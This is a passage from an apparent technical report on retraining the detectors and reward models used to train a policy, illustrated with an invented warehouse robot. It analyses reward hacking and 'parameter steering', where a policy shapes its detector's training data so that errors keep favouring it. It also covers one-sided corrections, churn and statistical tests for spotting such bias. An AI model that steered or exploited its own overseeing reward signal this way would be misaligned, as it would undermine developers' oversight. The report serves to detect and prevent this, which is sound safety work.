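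But the robot was already stacking the wrong cube a fifth of the time before training. The current policy's cases are much less informative about things it doesn't do. Suppose version 1 reliably caught parcels with a caved-in side, so the robot learned never to squeeze the sides, and version 2 no longer catches them. For these parcels s is large and positive, but p(x) is zero, so they add nothing to the robot's gain. Once the robot trains against version 2, it may discover that squeezing the sides is no longer penalized. This problem may be common, since training keeps a policy away from whatever the old detector reliably penalized.

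Wang and colleagues measured how quickly such forecasts lose accuracy. They forecast how their edits would rank by how much each widened the gap between the reward model's scores and those of two stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual one. By step 200, the deliberate edits ranked in the reverse of the forecast order, although the forecast ranking of three real upgrades still held. The reversal seemed to happen because the policy had moved further. When they recalculated the covariance at a later checkpoint, some of the incentives had grown or changed sign.

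Developers can save checkpoints of the policy as it trains on version 1, from the untrained robot to the fully optimized one, and calculate the gain for each. If crushed corners rise from 10% to 25% to 40% of parcels at the expense of intact ones, the gain in the three-parcel example rises from 0.0125 to about 0.022 and then 0.032. A steady rise is better evidence than a single comparison because it shows that the detector's changes correspond to what training did to the robot. Early checkpoints also cover some behaviour that the optimized robot has abandoned. A barely trained robot still squeezes the sides of parcels, so its gain would include those parcels.

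The checkpoints should continue past the point where training seems to have worked. Wolf and colleagues compared their reward models' scores with those of the "gold" model every 300 steps over 6,000 steps of training. The scores grew more alike at first, but in every round they diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point, and they diverged fastest in the first round. They were closest in the middle of the run, so ending the checks there would have missed the later divergence.

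### Training a policy on version 2

The remaining option is to train a policy on version 2 and calculate s on the parcels it produces. This is the only direct way to find out where the new boundary leads a policy, but it requires a full training run.

A hand-built example by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shows that a retrained policy can end up somewhere unexpected. An agent chooses among four end states. A faulty reward sends it to the first, while the reference policy goes to the third. One correction lowers the reward of the first state, and the retrained agent goes to the fourth, which neither policy had visited and whose reward hadn't changed. On the old policy's cases, the correction would show up only as a lower reward. The fourth state happened to be the best one, but the old cases wouldn't have revealed that either.

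The new policy's starting point matters because a reward learned alongside one policy can suit that policy and still mislead a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot while learning its reward from comparisons of its behaviour. They then froze the reward and trained new robots on it from scratch. When the original robot got more training between rounds of comparisons, it ran better, but the new robots did worse. The likely reason is that a skilled robot supplies mostly examples of good running, so the reward is learned from few examples of other behaviour. In a simpler two-room world, the learned reward gave spuriously high values to places that the original agent rarely visited.

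Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the same test on their repaired rewards. They trained new policies with different random seeds for three simulated tasks: merging traffic on a motorway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. The new policies were close to optimal on all three tasks. When they trained for longer than they had during the repair, the traffic policy did not get worse and the pandemic policy improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. They recommend training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used.

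This is encouraging for repair, but the labels were simulated from the true reward with some random error, so no labeler consistently misjudged the same kind of behaviour. The repair was also made to a written formula rather than a detector. The insulin result suggests that a test of version 2 should last at least as long as the training the developers plan. A warehouse robot that keeps learning for months may train well past the point where a short test looked fine.

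Continuing from the current policy takes less training than starting again, but it can hide problems. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that carried on from the previous round often no longer gave varied enough answers to learn anything new. A robot that continues from its current policy may likewise fail to find the squeezed sides, and the test would then make version 2 look safer than it is.

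Starting from scratch doesn't guarantee that a policy finds every exploit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong rewards barely affect training if the outputs that earn them are rare enough at the start. The threshold for "rare enough" shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so finding no exploits in a short run is weak evidence that there are none. Developers can make the test more informative by using longer runs and several different starting policies.

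The gain is also bound to look larger on the retrained policy's cases. Suppose each policy is the best possible for its own version. Then the new policy earns at least as much as the old one under version 2, and the old policy earns at least as much as the new one under version 1. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

gain on the new policy's cases ≥ gain on the old policy's cases

This holds for any change to the detector, including a random one, and a fixed penalty for straying from a starting policy cancels out. The retrained policy is therefore useful for finding where the boundary has moved, but its gain should be compared with a higher baseline than the current policy's gain.

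### How certain the difference is

Both versions of the detector classify the same parcels, so the uncertainty about a given update comes mostly from which parcels were sampled. In the three-parcel example, if there are a thousand parcels from each policy and all flips within each kind go the same way, the difference of 0.0195 has a standard error of about 0.0074. The 95% interval runs from 0.005 to 0.034, which narrowly excludes zero.

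That calculation treats parcels as independent, but a bin of soft boxes produces many crushed corners in a row, which the detector judges in much the same way. If the parcels come in bins of 50 and s has a correlation of only 0.05 within a bin, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 49 × 0.05), or 1.86. The interval then extends from −0.007 to 0.046 and includes zero.

Developers can allow for this by resampling whole episodes, here bins, instead of single parcels. They draw bins at random with replacement until they have as many as they started with, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

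The robot's training is another source of chance, because the same procedure with a different random seed may produce a robot that crushes fewer corners. This matters only if the claim is about robots trained this way, rather than this particular robot. In that case, the developers need several training runs and have to resample those too. Luo and colleagues resampled both their training runs and the starting conditions of their test episodes. They also shuffled the labels on their runs to see how often chance would produce so large a gap between the learned reward and the simulator's own. With five runs for each reward, they got p = .008, the smallest possible two-sided value, since there are only 252 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five.

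Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first reported three seeds and later added six more, each an independent run of the whole procedure, including the simulated preference labels. A few runs differed greatly from the rest, so they dropped the two best and two worst and averaged the middle five. This gives a more stable estimate of typical performance, but a warehouse operator would also want to look at the discarded runs, because one of them could have produced the robot that found the exploit.

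More runs help only if they vary what the conclusion is about. For each setting, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards and trained five new robots on each. That gives fifty robots, but a conclusion about how the rewards turn out rests on a sample of ten. Similarly, testing fifty robots on one version 2 of the detector would show how that version affects robots, but very little about what the next retraining will do.

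## What the measure shows when nothing favours the policy

When nothing in a retraining favours the policy, the policy's gain (its average change in reward per parcel) is usually below zero. The gain to expect in this case is called the baseline. Developers who assume that it is zero, because they expect the robot's gains and losses to cancel out, can overlook a good deal of laundering.

### Few flags left to lose

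Training teaches the robot to avoid penalties, so by the end the detector flags few of its parcels. A random change of verdict is then much more likely to add a flag than to remove one.

In an invented case, version 1 flags 50 of the robot's 1,000 parcels, and retraining flips 4% of all verdicts at random. This adds flags to 38 of the 950 unflagged parcels and removes them from 2 of the 50 flagged ones. The robot's gain is (2 − 38) / 1,000 = −0.036 flags per parcel, although the flips were pure chance. If the detector flags a share f of a policy's parcels and a share c of the verdicts flip at random, then

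baseline = c × f − c × (1 − f) = −c × (1 − 2f)

which is negative whenever the detector flags fewer than half of the parcels.

Subtracting the comparison policy's gain removes most but not all of this effect. If version 1 flags 150 of every thousand parcels that people move, their baseline is −0.028, and the difference between the two policies should be −0.008 rather than zero.

Suppose the real retraining adds 20 flags to the robot's parcels and removes 20. This looks balanced, and the standard tests show no imbalance. The sign test ignores every case that stayed the same and treats each remaining case as the toss of a fair coin. Its p-value is the chance that fair tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the data. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses the test to compare two language models. One won 242 comparisons and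 lost 201, with 374 ties left out, which gives a one-sided p of .029.

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947, applies the same idea to two sets of yes-or-no verdicts on the same cases. With a flags added and r flags removed, the statistic is

(a − r)² / (a + r)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are few flips, statisticians use exact coin-toss probabilities instead, which makes it the sign test.

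When 20 flags are added and 20 are removed, the statistic is 0 and the p-value is 1. But random flips should have removed only about 2 flags, and the chance of their removing 20 or more is less than one in a trillion. Conversely, the harmless result of 38 added and 2 removed gives a statistic of 32.4, which looks like very strong evidence that the update was biased against the robot.

Both tests are valid checks of whether the share of flagged parcels has changed, and with 20 flips each way it hasn't. The baseline depends on how many parcels were originally flagged, but both tests discard the unchanged cases, which hold most of that information.

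Real flips are less evenly spread than in this example. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) trained the same image classifier repeatedly on the same data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, two training runs disagreed on 2.6% of the images the classifier got right and 53.8% of those it got wrong. A damage detector has only two possible verdicts, so flipping a wrong one always makes it right. If its flips are similarly concentrated, even a routine retraining will correct a good share of its mistakes. Most of the mistakes on a trained robot's parcels benefit the robot.

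### Scores that were too generous

A parcel can score well because it is sound or because the detector overrates it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so it selects for both.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each of 100 cases has a true value, and the detector's score is that value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring case has an expected score of 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. True values and errors have the same variance, so on average half of this score, about 1.77, is error.

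If a retrained detector scores the same case with a fresh, independent error, the new error averages zero and the score falls by 1.77. If the old and new errors have a correlation of 0.5, the new error averages 0.89 and the score falls by about 0.89. In general,

expected fall = (1 − ρ) × (1 − h) × σ × m

where ρ is the correlation between the old and new errors, h is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m is the expected maximum in standard deviations. The last three factors give the overestimate, and appear in this form in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026). The factor 1 − ρ extends the formula to a retrained detector whose errors vary as much as the old one's.

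Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options each have a true value of 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, to 0.54 at a separation of 1 and 0.07 at a separation of 3. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction; their original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00. For the robot, the separation is how much the damage differs between its possible grips. If several fast grips do similar damage, which one training favours will depend mostly on the detector's errors.

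How far the robot's reward then falls depends on whether the new version repeats the old errors. Real detectors repeat many of them. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a chatbot's answer is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, and its next version confidently passed 29. Two classifiers from other developers confidently passed 15 and 16 of the original 30. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, each would have passed about 3.

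Systematic errors of this kind have a correlation close to 1 between versions, so the robot keeps the reward it gets from them. Collecting new data doesn't remove these errors either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) reports that using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy removes the overestimate caused by random noise but leaves any bias in the predictive model. The optimizer's curse therefore always lowers the baseline in this model, by an amount that can range from negligible to large.

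The same effect can distort the developers' accuracy tests. If they chose version 1 because it did well on a test set, its score there is probably too high. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that an equally accurate successor will on average score no better on that set. A fresh test set avoids the problem.

### Honest labels and exploited errors

These two effects would occur even if nobody corrected any labels. When staff correctly label the parcels the robot handled, the robot's undeserved reward falls further. Gauthier and colleagues derive a formula for this.

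Let r be the detector's score for how sound a parcel is, and u the correct score. Training on the parcel with a squared-error loss reduces ½(r − u)².

1. The gradient of this loss with respect to the detector's parameters is (r − u)∇r. Here ∇r lists how fast the score changes with each parameter.
2. A training step of size η changes the parameters by −η(r − u)∇r.
3. For a small step, the change in the score is roughly the change in each parameter times the matching entry of ∇r, added up.

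This gives

new score − old score ≈ −η × (r − u) × ‖∇r‖²

where ‖∇r‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ∇r, which can't be negative. The score therefore falls if it was too high and rises if it was too low, in proportion to the error. If η‖∇r‖² is 0.1, a crushed corner that scores 0.9 but deserves 0.2 drops by 0.07. The optimizer's curse means that the robot's parcels are overrated on average, so correct labels should reduce its reward.

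The formula assumes a correct label, a squared-error loss, a score that varies smoothly with the parameters, and one small step on the same parcel whose score is being predicted. Gauthier and colleagues obtain a similar result for detectors trained on pairwise comparisons, but replace the overestimate with the detector's overconfidence that one answer is better than another.

Real retraining takes many steps on many parcels, and each step also moves the scores of other parcels. By the same derivation, a step on parcel x changes the score of parcel z by about

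−η × (r(x) − u(x)) × (∇r(x) · ∇r(z))

The last factor, the dot product, is large and positive if the detector processes the two parcels in similar ways. Correcting the detector on one crushed corner will then lower the scores of others like it, including some that nobody labelled. The product can also be negative, so a correction may raise the scores of unrelated parcels.

Gauthier and colleagues also use the formula in reverse. The true value is usually unknown, so they take the change in score between successive versions as a rough guide to the old version's error. A falling score suggests that the old score was too high. This is risky if the labels may be wrong, because u in the formula is actually the label the staff entered. If the staff accept a crushed corner as sound, its score rises towards the false label, and the reversed formula implies that version 1's score was too low.

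If the detector's main fault is that it flags too many things, as with the scuffed tape, correct labels raise the robot's reward instead, and an honest retraining can have a gain well above zero.

The three effects also overlap. A trained robot has few flags partly because the detector overrates its parcels, so adding up separate estimates of each effect would count some of the fall twice. The developers therefore need to measure the baseline directly.

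### How often verdicts change anyway

The first step in measuring the baseline is to find how many verdicts an ordinary retraining changes. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) named the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different verdicts "churn". Churn can vary widely for the same two accuracies. If version 1 is 90% accurate and version 2 is 91% accurate, churn could be as low as 1%, if every changed verdict is a correction. It could also be 19%, if version 2 corrects all of the old errors and makes new ones on another 9% of cases.

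Several groups have measured churn under different conditions. Bhojanapalli and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the sources of randomness in training. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, added training data for models that predict from census, credit and mortgage records. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained models of chemical properties on random resamples of the same data.

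| What changed between versions | Churn | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Only tiny variations in how graphics chips calculate | 3.7% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| Random starting values and the order of the data | 5.7% to 26.8% | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| 5% of the training data | 0.7% to 2.9% | Watson-Daniels and colleagues |
| Half of the training data | 4.2% to 5.8% | Watson-Daniels and colleagues |
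| A new random resample of the training data | 8.0% to 21.8% | Prastalo and Jablonka |
| An update to Jev | 0.7% to 1.8% | Lee and colleagues |

The rates differ mainly because the 26.8% comes from sorting images into 100 classes and the 5.7% from sorting them into ten. In Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments, accuracy differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between retrainings, far less than churn. The 4% in the parcel example is therefore plausible, but developers can't assume that another detector's rate applies to their own.

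Churn is also only a total, so it doesn't show how many flips add flags, how many remove them, or which policy's parcels they affect.

### Repeating the retraining with shuffled labels

The developers can estimate the baseline by repeating the retraining many times in a way that can favour the robot only by chance. This report adapts the procedure from standard permutation tests, and nobody seems to have published it for a concept detector.

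Say staff re-inspected several thousand training photographs and relabelled 300, of which 240 went from "damaged" to "undamaged" and 60 the other way. The developers then follow these steps:

1. They sort the re-inspected photographs into groups with the same original label and similar scores from version 1.
2. Within each group, they undo the real relabelings and make the same number of relabelings on photographs chosen at random.
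3. They retrain the detector on these labels with a new random seed, changing nothing else.
4. They calculate the policy's gain, and its difference from the comparison policy's gain, on the same parcels as for the real version 2.
5. They repeat this, for example, 199 times.

The p-value is the position of the real retraining among the repeats:

p = (1 + number of repeats with a gain at least as large) / (1 + number of repeats)

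In an invented result, the repeats have an average gain of −0.034 flags per parcel, with a standard deviation of 0.006, and none is higher than −0.015. The real retraining adds 20 flags and removes 20, so its gain is zero. That gives a p-value of 1/200 (.005) and puts the robot 0.034 flags per parcel above the repeats' average. The difference is worth 170 points per thousand parcels, even though the robot's total reward hasn't changed.

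The repeats keep the number of relabellings in each direction, because a correction that mostly changes "damaged" to "undamaged" will make most detectors more lenient, whichever photographs it affects, and the baseline should include that leniency. The shuffling removes any link between whether a photograph is relabelled and whether it shows the kind of parcel the robot produces.

The result depends on how the photographs are grouped. If the developers also matched them by type of damage, the shuffle would only move relabelings of crushed corners to other crushed corners. Every repeat would then favour the robot about as much as the real retraining did, and the test would miss the effect. If they didn't match photographs at all, many relabelings would land on obviously torn or obviously intact parcels, which no labeler would have got wrong. The repeats would then produce strange detectors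 and a meaningless baseline. Matching on version 1's score keeps the shuffled relabelings among cases of similar difficulty, but it can still hide some of the effect because version 1 gives many crushed corners similar scores.

A position far above the repeats could still come from a genuine repair, since repairs are also concentrated on particular kinds of parcel.

The developers should also retrain the detector a few times with the real labels and new seeds. If the gain stays near zero, the labels probably caused it. If the gain averages −0.030 and only the released version reached zero, that version's higher gain was due to chance. It still matters, because the released detector is the one that rewards the robot.

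These extra runs also help sort individual flips. Watson-Daniels and colleagues trained sets of about equally good networks on the same data and noted the cases where they disagreed. With standard networks, these cases included 73% to 85% of those that flipped after a small data update, and 47% to 68% of those that flipped after a large one. Parcels that flip in the real retraining but never when only the seed changes are therefore good ones to inspect first.

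### What the repeats hold fixed

The repeats use the same robot, the same comparison policy and the same test parcels, so the result applies only to those. They also draw on the same pool of re-inspected photographs. If the robot has filled that pool with photographs of crushed corners, even random relabelings will mostly affect crushed corners, and the baseline will include the advantage this gives the robot's policy. To detect that advantage, the developers need another set of repeats that uses photographs of parcels moved by people.

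The repeats should also include everything else the developers do when they release a version, even steps that seem purely technical, since these can matter too. Lee and colleagues, for example, used Jev with a confidence threshold and had a stronger model check any verdict below it. They chose the lowest threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 calibration examples were correct. This rule gave 0.93 for the first version of Jev and would have given 0.86 for the next, a difference due to one or two of the examples.

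The lower threshold would have let more verdicts through unchecked, although the judge had hardly changed. Lee and colleagues kept 0.93 because 97.3% of the new version's confident verdicts were correct at that threshold. They choose a new threshold only when the old one no longer satisfies the rule.

A small change in the damage detector's threshold could affect the robot more than people, because training may have left many of the robot's parcels just below it. If the developers choose a new threshold for each version, they must do so in every repeat too. Otherwise the baseline will vary too little, and a chance difference in calibration could look like a change that favours the robot. Freezing the threshold is simpler, and the developers can test any later change to it separately.

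The same applies if the developers discard versions that fail a check. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives an example of how much this distorts the result. Suppose an update makes a model worse by one unit, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The error averages zero over all such updates, but 1.53 units over those that appear to be improvements. A released version 2 that passed such a check should therefore be compared only with repeats that also passed it.

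### How many flips are enough

Cormier and colleagues calculated how lopsided flips must be for a one-sided sign test to detect the imbalance at the 5% level. They were counting improvements, but the same arithmetic applies to flips that favour a policy. The last column shows how large the true share of favourable flips must be for the test to detect the imbalance 95% of the time.

| Flips | Favourable flips needed | True favourable share needed |
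|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 96% |
| 100 | 59 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 52% |

These figures assume a baseline in which half the flips are favourable. In the parcel example, random flips would add 38 flags and remove 2, so the baseline is 5%. With that baseline, only 5 of the 40 flips need to be favourable for a significant result, instead of 26. Using the right baseline therefore makes the test much more sensitive, but it also makes a false positive more likely if the baseline is estimated too low. For example, 5 favourable flips would not be significant if the true baseline were 15%.

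The table also assumes that flips are independent, but parcels from the same bin tend to flip together. With 50 parcels per bin and the correlation of 0.05 used earlier, 40 flips provide only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

The policy's gain can be calculated without labels, so more flips are easy to collect. Cormier and colleagues describe running both versions of a model on a billion unlabelled examples and paying people to label only a sample of the flips. At 4% churn, the warehouse would need images of about 25,000 of the robot's parcels to find 1,000 flips.

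Adding more images can't remove the variation between retrainings, however. If the repeats' gains have a standard deviation of 0.006 even on an unlimited number of parcels, a single update has to exceed the baseline by about 0.020 for a 95% chance of detection. That is 20 flags per thousand parcels, or 100 points. More repeats give a better estimate of the baseline but don't lower this limit. The number of repeats also determines the smallest possible p-value. With ten repeats it is 1/11, which is too large to reach the 5% level.

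The developers can lower the limit by making the detector more stable. Prastalo and Jablonka trained five networks on different resamples of the data and averaged their predictions. This cut churn by 40% to 54% on all nine tasks without reducing accuracy. Averaging five networks trained on the same resample did not reduce churn consistently. A warehouse using this method would have to apply it to both the released detector and the repeats, which would take about five times as much training.

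## How corrections come to favour the policy without anyone intending it

A gain above the baseline shows that something in the retraining favoured the robot, but not that anyone intended it to. Ordinary decisions can have this effect, including which verdicts the staff re-check, which parcels go into the training set, and whose judgment counts as the label. Each produces a different pattern of flips, and the tests described so far can miss some of these patterns.

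### Re-checking only the flags

People re-check the verdicts that cause trouble. Somebody looks at a flagged parcel, while one without a flag goes straight onto the truck.

In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 parcels are damaged. Version 1 of the detector flags 80 of these and 45 of the 900 sound ones. Reviewers who are right 95% of the time re-check only the 125 flagged parcels. They clear about 43 sound parcels and 4 damaged ones. All 47 changes remove a penalty, and about 91% of them are right. The 20 damaged parcels that version 1 missed stay recorded as undamaged because nobody re-checks them.

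This is a sensible way to use the reviewers' time. Version 1 made 65 mistakes, and only about 26 wrong labels remain after the re-check. If the same reviewers had replaced the verdicts on all 1,000 parcels with their own, their 5% error rate would have left 50 wrong labels. A manager who wanted accurate labels for little money would choose the one-sided check.

However, it changes whom the mistakes help. Of version 1's 65 mistakes, 45 lower the robot's score, while about 24 of the 26 that remain benefit the robot.

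The problem gets worse if the reviewers recheck the surviving flags before each release. The table is calculated assuming that they have an independent 5% chance of error on each pass and that each new version of the detector reproduces the corrected labels exactly.

| Invented example | Sound parcels cleared | Damaged parcels cleared | Changes that are right | Damaged parcels still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
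| Round 1 | 42.8 | 4.0 | 91% | 76.0 |
| Round 2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 36% | 72.2 |
| Round 3 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3% | 68.6 |

The first round removes almost all the false alarms. Most changes after that are reviewers mistakenly removing correct flags, and the procedure has no step that could restore them. After ten rounds, 48 of the original 80 correct flags remain. Real reviewers would probably make mistakes on the same ambiguous parcels each time, so the losses would level off sooner. Still, an audit of the first round would make the procedure look much better than it is.

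Repair logs like Wayfair's are one-sided in this way because only flagged parcels enter the lane that produces them. Singh and colleagues instead had people check their robot's likely successes, so most corrections could only reduce its reward. Those corrections are also one-sided, but they work against the policy, which is usually safer when optimization pushes the policy to exploit errors.

### The same shortcut in medicine

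Medical researchers have argued for decades about this kind of re-checking, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. It arises when a new test may be better than the test used to judge it.

Chlamydia testing is the standard case. The older reference method, growing the bacteria in a culture, can miss infections. A newer kind of test amplifies the bacteria's genetic material and may find infections that the culture missed, but a direct comparison would count these as false positives. In discrepant analysis, researchers therefore run a further test on people who are positive on the new test but negative on the culture. They reclassify the confirmed cases as infected and recalculate the new test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative).

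Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people in a study are infected. The culture detects 70 of them and never gives a false positive. The new test detects 90 but also wrongly reports 27 uninfected people as positive, and the two tests miss infections independently. Then 54 people are positive only on the new test, and 27 of them are infected. A perfect third test identifies those 27.

| Invented example | Sensitivity of the new test | Specificity of the new test |
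|---|---|---|
| True value | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Estimate with the culture as the truth | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Estimate after discrepant analysis | 92.8% | 97.0% |

The re-check corrects the estimate of specificity almost completely, but it makes the estimate of sensitivity too high. Both tests missed 3 infected people, and nobody re-examined them, so the new test appears to have found 90 of 97 infections instead of 90 of 100.

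*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (1998) defends discrepant analysis. It compared the method with relying on the culture, under conditions suited to chlamydia testing, and concluded that discrepant analysis produces a small bias in specificity, generally less than the culture does. The estimate of sensitivity, however, depended critically on whether the culture's own specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

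In the invented study, if the culture is falsely positive for 9 of the 900 uninfected people, the estimated sensitivity drops from 92.8% to 85.2%. The new test correctly gives nearly all of these nine a negative result, but the re-check only covers people who are positive on the new test and negative on the culture. The nine therefore count as infections that the new test missed.

So the bias can be positive or negative, although Lipman and Astles (1998) found in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that it is usually positive. The bias also depends on the third test. If that test shares some of the new test's weaknesses and wrongly confirms 10 of the 27 false positives, the estimates rise to 93.5% and 98.1%, both higher than the true values.

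The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) goes further and tells manufacturers not to report figures revised in this way. Its reason is that the method assumes, without evidence, that two tests are right whenever they agree. Even with a perfect third test, resolving only the disagreements can show which of the two tests is right more often, but not by how much. To estimate accuracy without bias, researchers have to apply a reference standard to at least some of the cases on which the tests agree.

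For the warehouse, this means re-checking a random sample of the parcels that nobody flagged. In the first example, 20 of these 875 parcels are damaged, so a sample of 200 would contain four or five. A single reviewer with a 5% error rate would also mark about ten sound parcels as damaged, so the sample is only useful if several people judge each parcel independently. That is expensive, which may be why teams skip the re-check.

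### Complaints that are usually justified

Evidence from image classifiers suggests that re-checking the verdicts a model disputes is not mostly a way of excusing its mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied what happens when benchmark builders keep only the images that existing models get wrong, on the assumption that these are the hard ones. Guo used the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection that two separate teams had already relabelled.

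All 66 classifiers in the main analysis got the same 1,892 of these photographs wrong. Among the 1,833 that the newer relabeling could settle, 61% had a wrong label (69% by the older relabeling), compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% were the kind of image benchmark builders hope to collect, with a correct label, a single labelled object, and no classifier naming anything that was there.

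The effect grows with the number of models that have to fail. Among the photographs that one standard classifier got wrong, 28% had a wrong label. Each time additional classifiers halved the number of remaining photographs, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.34. Guo compares such screens to label-error detectors. A common way to look for label errors is to rank the photographs by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label, and this did about as well at the same sample size, with 58% wrong labels.

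Targeting disputed verdicts therefore finds real errors very efficiently, but it finds only some of them. The wrong labels among the 1,833 photographs are about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. For each of the rest, at least one classifier gave the same wrong answer as the label and was marked correct, so correcting the label would lower that classifier's score. Correcting only the unanimous failures can't lower any classifier's score, because every classifier was already marked wrong on those images.

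The same applies to the parcel robot. A re-check of disputed flags could be right every time and still leave every undeserved reward in place.

The comparison with shuffled retrainings can also miss this kind of one-sidedness, because every repeat would also contain 47 relabelings that all remove a flag. Comparing the robot with people may not reveal it either, since reviewers who clear flags on everyone's parcels help the robot as well as people.

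The developers can check for this in the correction log, which should record version 1's verdict and the reviewer's for every parcel reviewed, including those where the two agreed. If the log contains only flagged parcels, the corrections could only go one way, whatever the photographs showed. If it contains both flagged and unflagged parcels, the developers can compare how often reviewers changed the verdict in each group.

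### A robot that fills the training set

The robot can also influence the detector even if reviewers check both kinds of verdict and never make a mistake. The parcels it handles become training data for the detector's next version, so a change in how it grips them changes what that version learns.

Gauthier and colleagues call this parameter steering. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. The policy moves first by producing cases, and the detector responds by fitting them. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the detector's parameters, and J the policy's reward. If φ* is the detector that results from training on the policy's cases, then

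dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) × (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the direct effect of a change in behaviour while the detector stays the same. For example, gripping harder saves time, so the robot earns more points per hour. The second term is the steering effect. Gripping harder also adds more examples of crushed corners to the next training set, which changes the detector and therefore what the robot earns.

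Standard training follows only the direct effect and ignores the policy's influence on the detector. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this makes the policy less safe, even though it removes the incentive to manipulate the detector. Correct labels lower the score of an overrated case, as in their one-step formula, so a policy trained to account for this would avoid overrated cases, whereas one trained on the direct effect alone seeks them out. By the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has often moved on to another. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, and propose adding an estimate of the missing term, the policy's influence on the detector, to its reward.

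The remedy depends on correct labels. If staff consistently mark a certain kind of crushed corner as acceptable, the missing term rewards the policy for producing more corners like that, and a policy with foresight would do worse than one without it.

### What the simulations found

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation where an action is a list of 50 numbers, three of which carry the signal that people care about while the other 47 are noise. An action's true value peaks at 10, but the detector scores actions with a weighted sum, which can't represent a peak because it always increases in some direction. After each of 300 rounds, the detector received the true value of the latest action and adjusted its weights. The ordinary policy still put more and more into the noise, and its true value fell while its score stayed high. The policy with the added term settled near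 the peak.

The detector in a second simulation was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. The simulation ran for 4,000 rounds, and each round added five correctly scored cases to a store of the latest 50. Across five random seeds, the ordinary policy consistently approached the best action and then drifted away, while the policy with the added term stayed near it.

Giving the detector 256 units in each layer largely eliminated the collapse, even under ordinary training. Increasing the store from 1 case to 500 did not reliably help, but keeping every case did. A store of 500 covers only the last 100 rounds, whereas the full history reaches 20,000 cases by the end.

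All the labels in these simulations came from a fixed formula for the true value. A policy can therefore keep benefiting from a detector's errors through repeated retraining, even when every label is correct, if the detector is too simple for the concept or loses what it learned from older cases.

The second problem could arise with caved-in sides, which the parcel robot stopped producing because version 1 caught them. If the developers train version 2 only on recent parcels, its training data will include almost no caved-in sides, and it may stop flagging them. This isn't laundering, because nobody entered a wrong label, but the next policy could exploit the gap just as easily.

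The theory behind the added term requires the detector's training loss to have a single lowest point and to curve upwards in every direction. Gauthier and colleagues checked this condition at 81 moments in a run of the second simulation, and it never held. Their simplified version of the term still pointed in nearly the same direction as the fuller calculation, so this may not matter much in practice, at least for small networks.

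### Evidence from a language model

The language-model experiment is closer to real practice but harder to interpret. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model. In each of 500 rounds, it wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the answer with the best combined score. A frozen copy of the original Llama model then compared this answer with one of its own, and the reward model learned from the comparison. Only the last layer of the reward model could change.

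Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The policy with the added term won 440 comparisons against the ordinary one and lost 256, with 121 ties. But this version of the term used the frozen model's preferences when choosing among the eight answers, and some of the policy's advantage probably came from this information about the "truth", which the ordinary policy lacked.

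The version that estimated the term from successive reward models, without using the frozen model, had a much narrower lead over the ordinary policy. In a direct comparison, it lost 446 to 232 to the version that did use the frozen model. Each policy came from a single training run. The experiment compared two ways of training against a changing reward model but didn't include training against a frozen one, so it can't show how much harm the retraining itself caused.

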